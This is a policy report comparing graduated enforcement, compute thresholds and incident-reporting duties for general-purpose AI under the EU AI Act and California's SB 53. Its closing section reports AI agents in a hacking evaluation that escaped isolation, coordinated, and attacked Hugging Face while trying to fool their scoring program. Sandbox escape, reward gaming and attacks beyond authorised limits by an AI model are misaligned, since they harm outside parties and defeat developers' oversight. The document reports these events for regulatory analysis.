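# Graduated enforcement powers over general-purpose AI under the EU AI Act and California SB 53

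## The two laws and what a graduated response means

The EU AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) both put special duties on the companies developing the most capable AI models. The EU law applies across the European market and also covers many other areas, from facial recognition to AI in medical devices. SB 53 is a state law that covers only a small group of developers, though several of the largest have their headquarters in California. Both laws respond to the worry that a very capable model could contribute to large-scale harm, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control. They differ most in the powers they give the authorities. The EU regulator can start with informal talks and go as far as taking a model off the market, while California can collect reports and sue for penalties.

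### The EU AI Act

The *EU AI Act* (2024) applies directly in every member state. Most of it covers AI systems, meaning finished products and services, but one chapter covers the models underneath them. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many products. The models behind chatbots are a familiar example. The provider is whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name, whether or not they charge for it or have offices in Europe.

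Providers must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Some open-source providers are exempt from the first two duties. Heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk, which is a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation as examples. The Act identifies models with systemic risk mainly by the computing power used to train them. Their providers must test them adversarially, assess and reduce the systemic risks, secure them against attack, and report serious incidents, the Act's term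 for events causing listed harms, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

A provider can show that it meets these duties by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary EU code from July 2025. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code and that Meta did not. A provider can lawfully stay outside the Code, but it must then demonstrate another adequate way of complying.

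Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can enforce the duties on general-purpose models. Its AI Office supervises these models day to day, while the Commission makes the formal decisions. A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts advises the AI Office and can send it a qualified alert, which is a formal, reasoned warning about a model.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The duties on providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's power to enforce them began only on 2 August 2026, so for a year the AI Office could not compel providers to comply. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, has since postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems. It did not change the August 2026 enforcement date for general-purpose models, as the law firm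 WSGR confirmed the day after the powers took effect.

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). Its duties and penalties took effect together, without the one-year grace period between them that the EU AI Act allows.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers frontier developers, meaning those who have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is one whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The law's central term, catastrophic risk, means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. The model must contribute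 by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that sets out how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new model, and must report critical safety incidents to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). There are four kinds of critical safety incident, including one in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that raises catastrophic risk. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for civil penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation.

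The legislature chose this modest scale after Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for a hearing that September, describes the new bill as "very light-touch" and lists what lawmakers had changed to meet objections. They had dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The bill required developers to explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risk, but set no standard for how safe a model must be.

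### Why measures might rise and fall by degrees

A regulator who suspects that a model is dangerous rarely has proof. The developer holds most of the evidence, including test results, information about safeguards and records of what went wrong. Outsiders can run their own tests, but a test showing that a model can explain how to grow a pathogen doesn't show whether an amateur could follow the explanation. The regulator therefore risks either pulling a harmless model off the market, which hurts its developer and every business that has built on it, or waiting for certainty until the harm has already happened.

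Small steps help because they place little burden on developers. A request for documents takes some staff time, so even a slim chance of serious harm justifies one. Withdrawing a model is far more burdensome and requires far better evidence. Small steps also produce the evidence needed to justify larger ones. Suppose researchers report that a new model gives unusually good advice on making a nerve agent. The regulator asks for the developer's own test results. These are thin, so the regulator runs an evaluation, which confirms the researchers' report. It then orders the developer to block the model's answers on the subject until it has a better filter. Some months later, a second evaluation finds that the new filter works, and the regulator lifts the order.

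That is a graduated response, a set of measures ranked by severity, in which the regulator uses stronger measures as evidence of risk or non-compliance grows. The last step in the example depends on the order being reversible, meaning that the regulator can lift or relax it by a known procedure, at a tolerable cost, if the evidence of risk weakens.

The standard source for graduated enforcement is *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992). It sought to settle a long dispute over whether companies obey only under threat or whether persuasion works better, by proposing that regulators persuade first and punish if persuasion fails. Its enforcement pyramid has persuasion at the broad base, followed by a warning letter, a civil penalty, prosecution, suspension of the company's licence and, at the narrow tip, permanent revocation. Most cases should end near the base. If a company starts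 to cooperate, the regulator should move back down the pyramid, a strategy the book calls "provokable but forgiving".

Much of their argument concerns credibility. If an agency's only real power is to put a television station off the air, the sanction is so drastic that the agency can hardly ever use it, and the station knows this. Ayres and Braithwaite make the point more generally with five offences of rising seriousness and a law that has only two punishments, both suited to offences near the top of the range. The worst offence is punished too lightly, and the minor ones go unpunished because the public would find either punishment too harsh. A very severe law can therefore produce very little enforcement. Adding more levels of sanction closes these gaps and discourages stalling. A company that can delay compliance without penalty will often do so, but not if each month of delay brings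 a heavier sanction.

In the nursing homes and coal mines that Braithwaite observed, inspectors who arrived as friendly persuaders learned more than those who arrived as police. Staff would take an inspector aside and point to the problem. This carries over well to AI, where a regulator depends at least as heavily on what insiders are willing to tell it.

The enforcement pyramid fits AI less neatly because it is based mainly on conduct. Regulators escalate when a company refuses to cooperate, but an AI model's danger can change while its provider's conduct stays the same. A cooperative provider may discover that its model has a dangerous capability, while an uncooperative one may have a harmless model. Regulators therefore need powers that address both conduct and danger, and a power designed to punish refusal may be poorly suited to cases where the provider has cooperated.

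The usual objection to step-by-step escalation is that it may not be feasible where the risk is potentially catastrophic. Baldwin and Black (2008) made this point in *Really Responsive Regulation*, though they accepted that the pyramid was a considerable advance. In such cases the right reaction may be to go straight to the upper levels, because a warning letter is not much use if the next event is an attack on a power grid.

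Braithwaite (2005) had already replied, in *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economics*, that starting with dialogue is a presumption that compelling reasons can override. He keeps the presumption even for a nuclear plant whose breaches of safety law put thousands of lives at risk. One of his reasons is that companies are more likely to see coercion as legitimate, and to comply with it, when the regulator has tried talking first.

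The reply holds only if someone recognises a compelling reason in time and the law lets them act on it. Nuclear inspectors have decades of experience in recognising failing plants, but nobody has a comparable record for AI models, so the case for skipping steps will often rest on the same uncertain evidence that made small steps attractive. The AI Act does allow steps to be skipped. Dialogue is optional before each formal power, and the AI Office can go directly to an evaluation after a qualified alert. SB 53 doesn't offer this option because it has no higher level of enforcement to skip to.

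### Five questions and the steps themselves

Whether a power can really rise and fall with the evidence depends on its details, and five questions bring them out.

1. What triggers the step? It may be something the developer did, such as missing a deadline, or something learned about the model.
2. What standard of evidence applies? For an information request under the AI Act, the information need only be necessary for assessing compliance. An order to add safeguards requires an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk.
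3. Who decides, and how fast? SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents. The articles of the AI Act on information requests, evaluations and measures set no deadline for the Commission's own decisions.
4. What must the developer then do? The answer can be as light as sending a file or as heavy as recalling a product.
5. How does the step end? It may end when the developer complies, when the evidence changes or when a period runs out. A law may also be silent on the matter. Coming down can be hard in any case, since, as Baldwin and Black observed, punitive sanctions can spoil the relationship on which the gentler steps depend.

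The table lists the steps in each law, roughly from mildest to most severe. Fines are a partial exception in the EU list, because the Commission can impose them for the original infringement or for defiance of any of the formal steps listed above them.

| Law | Step | Who acts | What it means for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Technical compliance dialogue | AI Office | Informal talks about how it meets its duties |
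| AI Act | Structured dialogue (Articles 91–93) | AI Office | Talks that may come before a formal power |
| AI Act | Information request (Article 91) | Commission | Must supply documents and answers by a set date |
| AI Act | Model evaluation (Article 92) | AI Office, or experts whom the Commission appoints | Must give access to the model, which can include source code |
| AI Act | Commitments (Article 93(3)) | Commission, on the provider's offer | Its own proposed mitigations become legally binding |
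| AI Act | Compliance or mitigation measures (Article 93(1)(a) and (b)) | Commission | Must correct a breach or add safeguards |
| AI Act | Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93(1)(c)) | Commission | Must limit the model's availability or take it off the EU market |
| AI Act | Fine (Article 101) | Commission | Pays up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 | Publication | Frontier developer | Must publish a transparency report and, if large, its framework |
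| SB 53 | Risk summaries | Large frontier developer | Must send Cal OES summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| SB 53 | Incident report | Frontier developer | Must tell Cal OES within 15 days, or a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life or of serious injury |
| SB 53 | Civil penalty | Attorney General, through a court | If large, pays up to $1 million per violation |
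| SB 53 | Restriction of a model | Nobody | SB 53 contains no such power |

The powers in the EU column look much like the 1992 pyramid, and Christoph reads the three main ones (information, evaluation, measures) as an escalating sequence. The powers are stronger than the Act's wording suggests. The Commission "may request" a withdrawal, but a provider that ignores the request risks a fine.

SB 53 resembles another idea from the same book, Ayres and Braithwaite's "enforced self-regulation", in which a company writes its own rules, the state approves them, and the state steps in if the company fails to enforce them. Under SB 53, a large developer writes its own framework and faces a penalty for breaking it, but no official has to approve the framework beforehand. This gives a cautious developer some reason to promise little. SB 53 provides for injunctions only to protect employees who report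 dangers. A court order restricting a model would have to rest on some other law, and SB 53 leaves those other laws intact.

The AI Office has started with technical compliance dialogues, the mildest measure on its list, and intends to rely on them for much of its work. It calls them its "first tool of choice" in the European Commission's FAQ answer *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. It still used the first of those powers quickly. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers began.

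## Which models fall under the stricter duties

Mätzler reports that when the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, it asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about Article 55 of the AI Act, which contains their heavier duties. A model's class therefore affects what its provider owes and what the AI Office is likely to ask, even before anyone has found fault with the model. The EU and California both classify models mainly by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, but only the EU lets a provider dispute what that number implies.

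### Two ways into the EU class

Under *Article 51*, a general-purpose model belongs to the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it as having equivalent capabilities or impact. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.

The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the best models of the day, not by a fixed level of skill in areas such as chemistry or hacking. The European Commission expects this standard to change as capabilities grow, according to its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines don't bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

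The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as an addition or a multiplication). This avoids comparing each new model with its rivals, which would be slow and open to dispute. The Commission uses a lower figure, 10^23, as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose, provided it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Models that can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as playing chess or forecasting the weather, fall into neither group.

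### Counting the operations

For a standard large language model, the European Commission gives this approximation:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that involve each parameter for each token. About two occur while the model makes a prediction, and about four while the training program works out how to correct the model.

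A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

A model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations uses 3.6 times the EU threshold and a little over a third of California's. The Commission accepts estimates with a margin of error of 30%, and an error of that size would still leave this model above the EU threshold and below California's. Providers may also estimate the total from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the running time in seconds, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed actually achieved. For example, 16,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed, would take about 65 days to train the same model.

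| Illustrative model | Training tokens | Operations | Above the EU line (10^25)? | Above California's line (10^26)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 400 billion parameters | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 1.2 trillion parameters | 15 trillion | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 trillion parameters, 40 billion active per token | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^24 | No | No |

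The trillion-parameter model falls below both thresholds because it uses only a small share of its parameters (the active parameters) for any one token. This common design, called a mixture of experts, greatly reduces computation. For such models, the formula should use the number of active parameters.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on selected material, adds to the count. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the main training run as work on the same model. A model that used 9 × 10^24 operations in that run would cross the EU threshold if its provider used another 2 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Providers must also count the computation used to generate private synthetic data, including samples they discard. They can leave out safety testing and failed experiments.

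In distillation, a new model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "parent" model, which can pass on much of the parent's ability with a fraction of the compute. The provider must count the compute used to generate those outputs, unless the outputs are publicly accessible, but can leave out the far larger amount used to train the parent.

If a different company does the fine-tuning, the Commission's rule of thumb is that the company becomes the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original's training computation. For the 400-billion-parameter model, that means more than 1.2 × 10^25 operations. If the original was in the systemic-risk class, the new model is too, and the company must notify the Commission. Few modifications are that large. Stripping the safeguards from a downloadable model can take a tiny fraction of that computation, so it falls below the threshold,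 even though the Commission's underlying test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

Neither law counts the computation a model uses at run time. Many models now improve their answers by working on a problem for longer, or by running as agents that use tools and check their own results. The Act's preamble counts only activities meant to enhance a model "prior to deployment", so a provider that lets a model work for an hour instead of a minute may get a much more capable product with the same count. SB 53 counts only the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications.

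### Notifying the Commission and arguing back

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. Companies plan large training runs long in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total number of operations before training starts, and the two weeks can begin at that point. The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the provider reached it.

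Along with the notification, the provider may argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risks. The most natural argument is that the model used a lot of computation but still fell well short of the best models. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission wants to see benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training isn't finished, and strongly advises adding details of the architecture, the training data and the tools the model will use.

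The Commission doesn't accept that a model falls outside the class subject to stricter duties because its provider has made it safe or plans to. The reason is that safeguards need upkeep, and a provider whose good filters took its model out of the class would no longer have a duty to maintain them.

If the Commission plans to reject the provider's arguments, it first sends a draft decision, and the provider has a right to respond and see the file. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, and the stricter duties apply until the Commission decides. If it accepts the arguments, those duties stop as soon as it tells the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, or if the information behind the decision turns out to have been badly incomplete or misleading. The Commission can then reverse its decision.

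### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can also put a model into the class in two situations. If a provider fails to give a required notification, the Commission can designate the model. The duties then apply from the moment the model met the test, and the provider can be fined for not notifying. If a model falls below the threshold, the Commission can designate it on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. The duties then begin only when the provider learns of the decision.

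For a model below the threshold, the Commission must weigh the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Prighter's *Annex XIII* gives the first four and the website artificialintelligenceact.eu the remainder:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the computation used in training, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time or energy;
- the kinds of input and output, for example text, images or biological sequences;
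- benchmarks and evaluations, including how well the model adapts to new tasks, how autonomous it is and what tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access;
- the number of registered end-users.

The criteria are unweighted, and only the one on market reach has a cut-off. This gives the Commission wide discretion to include models that the operation count misses, which could be a distilled model with strong benchmark results or a modest model that becomes highly capable when it runs as an agent with the right tools.

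The Act is less clear about whether popularity alone could be enough for designation. Article 51 allows designation for equivalent "capabilities or an impact", which suggests that a widely used model of ordinary ability might qualify. But the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, so a provider designated mainly for its customer numbers would have a decent argument against the designation in court.

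### What Article 55 then requires

The two routes lead to the same duties, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out. The provider must:

1. evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, which includes adversarial testing, meaning deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, and keep records of that testing;
2. assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use;
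3. track and document serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities;
4. protect both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on against theft, misuse and attack.

Providers of open-source models in the class also lose their exemptions from the documentation duties. The Commission expects providers to continue their work on systemic risk throughout the model's life, so a single round of tests before release is not enough.

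Providers can rely on the Code of Practice to show compliance with these duties only until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, according to Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. EU standards bodies write this technical standard at the Commission's request. A provider that meets it is legally presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers.

### California's fixed tests

SB 53 has no equivalent of rebuttal or designation. Coverage depends only on its two thresholds, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. A developer whose only model is the 400-billion-parameter one in the example would have no duties under the law, whatever that model could do, and no official could impose them because of a bad test result.

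The revenue test does not measure how dangerous a model is. It has the reasonable aim of sparing smaller companies the costlier duties, but a well-funded laboratory with no products could train a model as powerful as any on the market and still not count as a large developer. It would not have to produce a frontier AI framework or regular summaries of risks from internal use.

SB 53 also requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Their transparency reports must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe to what extent outside evaluators took part. They must also give employees an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns about catastrophic dangers.

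By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must consider whether SB 53's definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer still fit the technology, and make recommendations to the legislature. Among other things, it must consider how simple a definition is to apply and whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will cover it. Only a new law can change a threshold, so a model that raised serious concerns in February could remain outside SB 53 for the rest of the year or longer.

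Leaving the Californian categories also depends little on evidence. A large developer returns to the lighter duties if its revenue falls below $500 million for a calendar year. A company that has trained a model above the compute threshold remains a frontier developer, because the definition covers past training.

### Getting out of the EU class

The AI Act has a procedure for releasing a model from the stricter duties, but only if the model became subject to them by designation. Starting six months after the designation, the provider may ask the Commission to reassess it. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. The Commission must consider the request, but it may decline to reassess and has no deadline. If it reassesses and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

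Suppose the Commission designates a distilled model in March because it performs nearly as well as the best models. By October, several new models perform far better, and most of the model's business users have moved to them. The provider now has new reasons to request a reassessment, since benchmark results and reach are both among the Annex XIII criteria. A provider that only thinks the Commission misjudged its model in March has no new reasons, so it would have to challenge the designation in the EU courts.

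Article 52 limits reassessment to models designated under its fourth paragraph, which concerns Annex XIII. This excludes models presumed to be in the class because they crossed the threshold of 10^25 operations, and models the Commission designated because their providers failed to notify it. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can contest the classification when it notifies the Commission. If its argument fails, or it doesn't argue because its model is among the most capable in the world at the time, the Act gives it no later opportunity to do so.

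This result is odd because the definition compares a model with the most advanced ones, so any model will eventually stop meeting it, yet providers of the larger models have no procedure for establishing that theirs has. A provider could argue that the presumption is rebuttable and that its model left the class automatically once others had overtaken it. The guidelines weigh against this argument, because the Commission looks at whether a model was among the most advanced "at the time of notification". No court has settled the matter. The drafters may have thought that a discretionary decision needs regular review but a general threshold doesn't, because the Commission can move the threshold for everyone.

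### The record up to December 2026

The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. As of early December 2026, there were no credible public reports of such a list or of any designation, successful rebuttal or reassessment. This doesn't prove that none exists, because Article 52 requires publication of the list but not of individual decisions, and a provider has little reason to publicize that it told the Commission its model was not especially capable.

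The AI Office must have some working list, or it couldn't have sent the extra Article 55 questions to the right companies. Outsiders have much less information. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German article on the threat of model recalls, reports that in September the Commission would not comment even on which model versions were available in the EU. Without a public list, researchers and business customers can't check whether a given model is subject to the stricter duties. It is also harder for the public to judge the scientific panel's power to recommend designations without knowing which models are already covered.

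Article 51 obliges the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. It does this through a delegated act, a rule that the Commission adopts and that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, from the news service MLex, reported that the Commission would brief governments on its plans in September 2025. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities and gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk.

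By April there was still no commitment to update the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update, and that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months. As of early December, there was no public report of a formal proposal to change the threshold.

### Is a count of operations evidence of risk?

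Critics of compute thresholds say that they measure a proxy for capability and give no evidence of risk. This description is correct. The European Commission itself calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", and capability is not the same as risk. Two providers could use the same amount of compute, but one might remove dangerous biology from its training data and offer the model only through a monitored service, while the other might leave the material in and let anyone download the model.

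Under recital 111 of the Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of generality, capabilities and the associated systemic risk. A single number fixed in 2023 has trouble meeting that standard for long. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (February 2025) identified efficiency gains, distillation and reinforcement learning as problems. As training becomes more efficient, developers can reach a given level of ability with fewer operations, so dangerous models may fall below the threshold. Meanwhile, the leading companies train with ever more computation, so models well behind the leaders also exceed it.

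The main reason to use training computation anyway is that a company can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. Capability tests come later and cost more, and people can dispute whether the testers tried hard enough to bring out what the model can do. The calculation is also simple enough for providers to do themselves, and it combines the size of the model and the amount of data in one figure.

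More important, the threshold doesn't have to be strong evidence of danger, because crossing it brings only the Article 55 duties. For a company that can afford a training run of that size, a mistaken classification is a nuisance at most, and the required testing produces evidence that the compute count can't supply. The threshold alone would be a poor reason to take a model off the market, and the Act doesn't use it that way. Even an order to add safeguards requires an evaluation that raises serious concern. On this view, the threshold works like the age at which people are invited for a medical screening, which prompts a check but isn't a sign of illness.

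That defence is convincing for deciding who must look for risks, but less so for deciding when they may stop, because the amount of compute used to train a model never falls, even if the model turns out to be harmless. A capability test would help, and the Commission has done some of the groundwork. Between September 2024 and June 2025, its Joint Research Centre ran a pool of experts on classifying models, which led to six reports, including one on compute thresholds and another on a broader framework for categorising models (European Commission, 2025). The Commission has not yet turned that work into binding criteria.

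Raising the threshold would be quicker and would spare the AI Office from supervising dozens of models that are no longer among the most advanced. But the Commission would then have to designate any dangerous models below the new threshold one at a time and defend each decision. Older models also remain just as dangerous after better ones appear. A model that could give useful help with a nerve agent in 2025 can give the same help in 2027, when it may rank fortieth and fall outside the definition of high-impact capabilities.

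## Reporting incidents

A model can come under the stricter duties because of the number of operations used to train it, but the authorities learn what it does after training mostly from its developer. Both laws therefore require developers to report certain events. These rules had their first serious test in the summer of 2026, when several companies disclosed that their AI agents (models that use tools and carry out long tasks with little supervision) had broken into the computers of outside organisations. A California official concluded that the best-known of these break-ins was not reportable under SB 53, but it is less clear whether it was reportable under EU law.

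### What counts as a serious incident in the EU

The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these results:

- (a) a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- (b) a disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible;
- (c) a breach of duties under EU law that are meant to protect fundamental rights;
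- (d) serious harm to property or the environment.

All four are harms that have already happened. An indirect contribution to the harm is enough, so an event can qualify if someone becomes gravely ill after following a chatbot's bad medical advice. The test for infrastructure is stricter. A cyberattack that shuts down a power station for a day might not meet it if engineers can restore everything, although the attack could still qualify through harm to health or property.

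Under the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, providers of models with systemic risk must report these incidents "without undue delay".

Article 55 applies to providers of models, but the Act defines a serious incident in terms of AI systems, meaning the working products that people build from models. An agent with tools is probably a system in this sense, but a provider might dispute whether a model alone can have a serious incident. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on serious incidents, published that September, covers high-risk AI systems and expressly excludes the duty on general-purpose models.

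### The Code's deadlines

Article 55 contains no number of days. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) supplies deadlines that depend on the type of harm.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
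| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU fundamental-rights duties | 15 days |

The deadline for reporting a death is longer than the one for a cyberattack. A likely reason is that other organisations can still protect themselves from an attack in progress, while it can take time to work out whether a chatbot played any part in a death.

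The deadline runs from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The company doesn't need proof that the model caused the harm, since a reasonable suspicion is enough. The initial report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the company's response and any actions it recommends to the authorities. If the company doesn't yet know some of this, it notes what is missing and reports anyway.

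While an incident remains unresolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days of resolution, and adds an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns the company has noticed while monitoring the model. An incident counts as resolved once the company has taken steps to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the risk. The AI Office doesn't have to agree that those steps were adequate, so the company in effect decides when an incident is resolved.

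The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025). The law firm act legal explains in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but adds that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

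Only companies that signed the Code have promised to meet its deadlines. A provider that did not sign, such as Meta, still has to report without undue delay, but it can argue about what counts as undue.

The scope of the five-day category is more uncertain. The Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, and under the Code's glossary the Act's definitions prevail if the two conflict. On a narrow reading, a signatory must report a breach within five days only if it also led to one of the four harms in the Act. On a broad reading, a serious breach is reportable in itself. The broad reading gives the category a clearer purpose, but the narrow one is closer to the Act. When the Code appeared, the law firm Latham & Watkins noted that it left open the criteria for reporting serious incidents.

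### California's four kinds of incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses a different term, critical safety incident, which covers four kinds of event:

1. someone accesses, alters or copies out a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury;
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
3. loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
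4. a frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, and does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour.

The first and third categories require at least one injury. The second requires catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. If someone stole a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would have no duty to report the theft under the first category. SB 53's whistleblower provisions use a wider version of that category, which includes property damage, to help determine which employees are protected. The wider version doesn't extend the developer's duty to report.

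Only the fourth kind requires no harm. It has several other conditions instead, and an event must meet all of them.

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report can be very short. Cal OES's form must have room for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description and whether it involved internal use of the model. If the developer learns more, it may send an amended report, but SB 53 doesn't require one and has no equivalent of the Code's four-weekly updates or final report. All frontier developers must report, but only large ones face a civil penalty if they fail to.

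Members of the public can also report incidents through the Cal OES web page that developers use, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Cal OES must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review those from the public.

The reports are exempt from California's public records law. Cal OES and the Attorney General may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an anonymised, aggregated summary each year of the incidents it has reviewed. So few companies train models of this size that Cal OES may have to keep the summary vague to prevent readers from identifying them.

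SB 53 also provides for a possible federal reporting scheme. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's and it is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rules. Following them counts as complying with California's, and breaking them violates SB 53. Cal OES must revoke the designation if the federal rules no longer meet the conditions.

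This spares companies from filing the same report twice, but it could leave California with no report, because reports under the federal scheme don't have to reach the state. The clause has had little to apply to so far because the United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law, as the San Francisco news site Mission Local pointed out after the summer's incidents. However, a guidance document would be enough for a designation.

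### Two break-ins and who knew about them

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, and it meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimated that about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and data. Many of these agents had received tasks that the test's design had accidentally made impossible, and they were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

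Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another research organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and received over a thousand of the agents' transcripts, which were so long that they left much of the analysis to AI agents they admitted were often unreliable. Their account of what the investigated agents did is still much better than anything an outsider could have assembled. It is weaker on what OpenAI did, because the agreed scope excluded earlier incidents, the company's investigation and its plans to fix the problems, and OpenAI could redact non-public information.

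Hugging Face found the intrusion and stopped it without help. OpenAI realised only some days later that its own test was responsible, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

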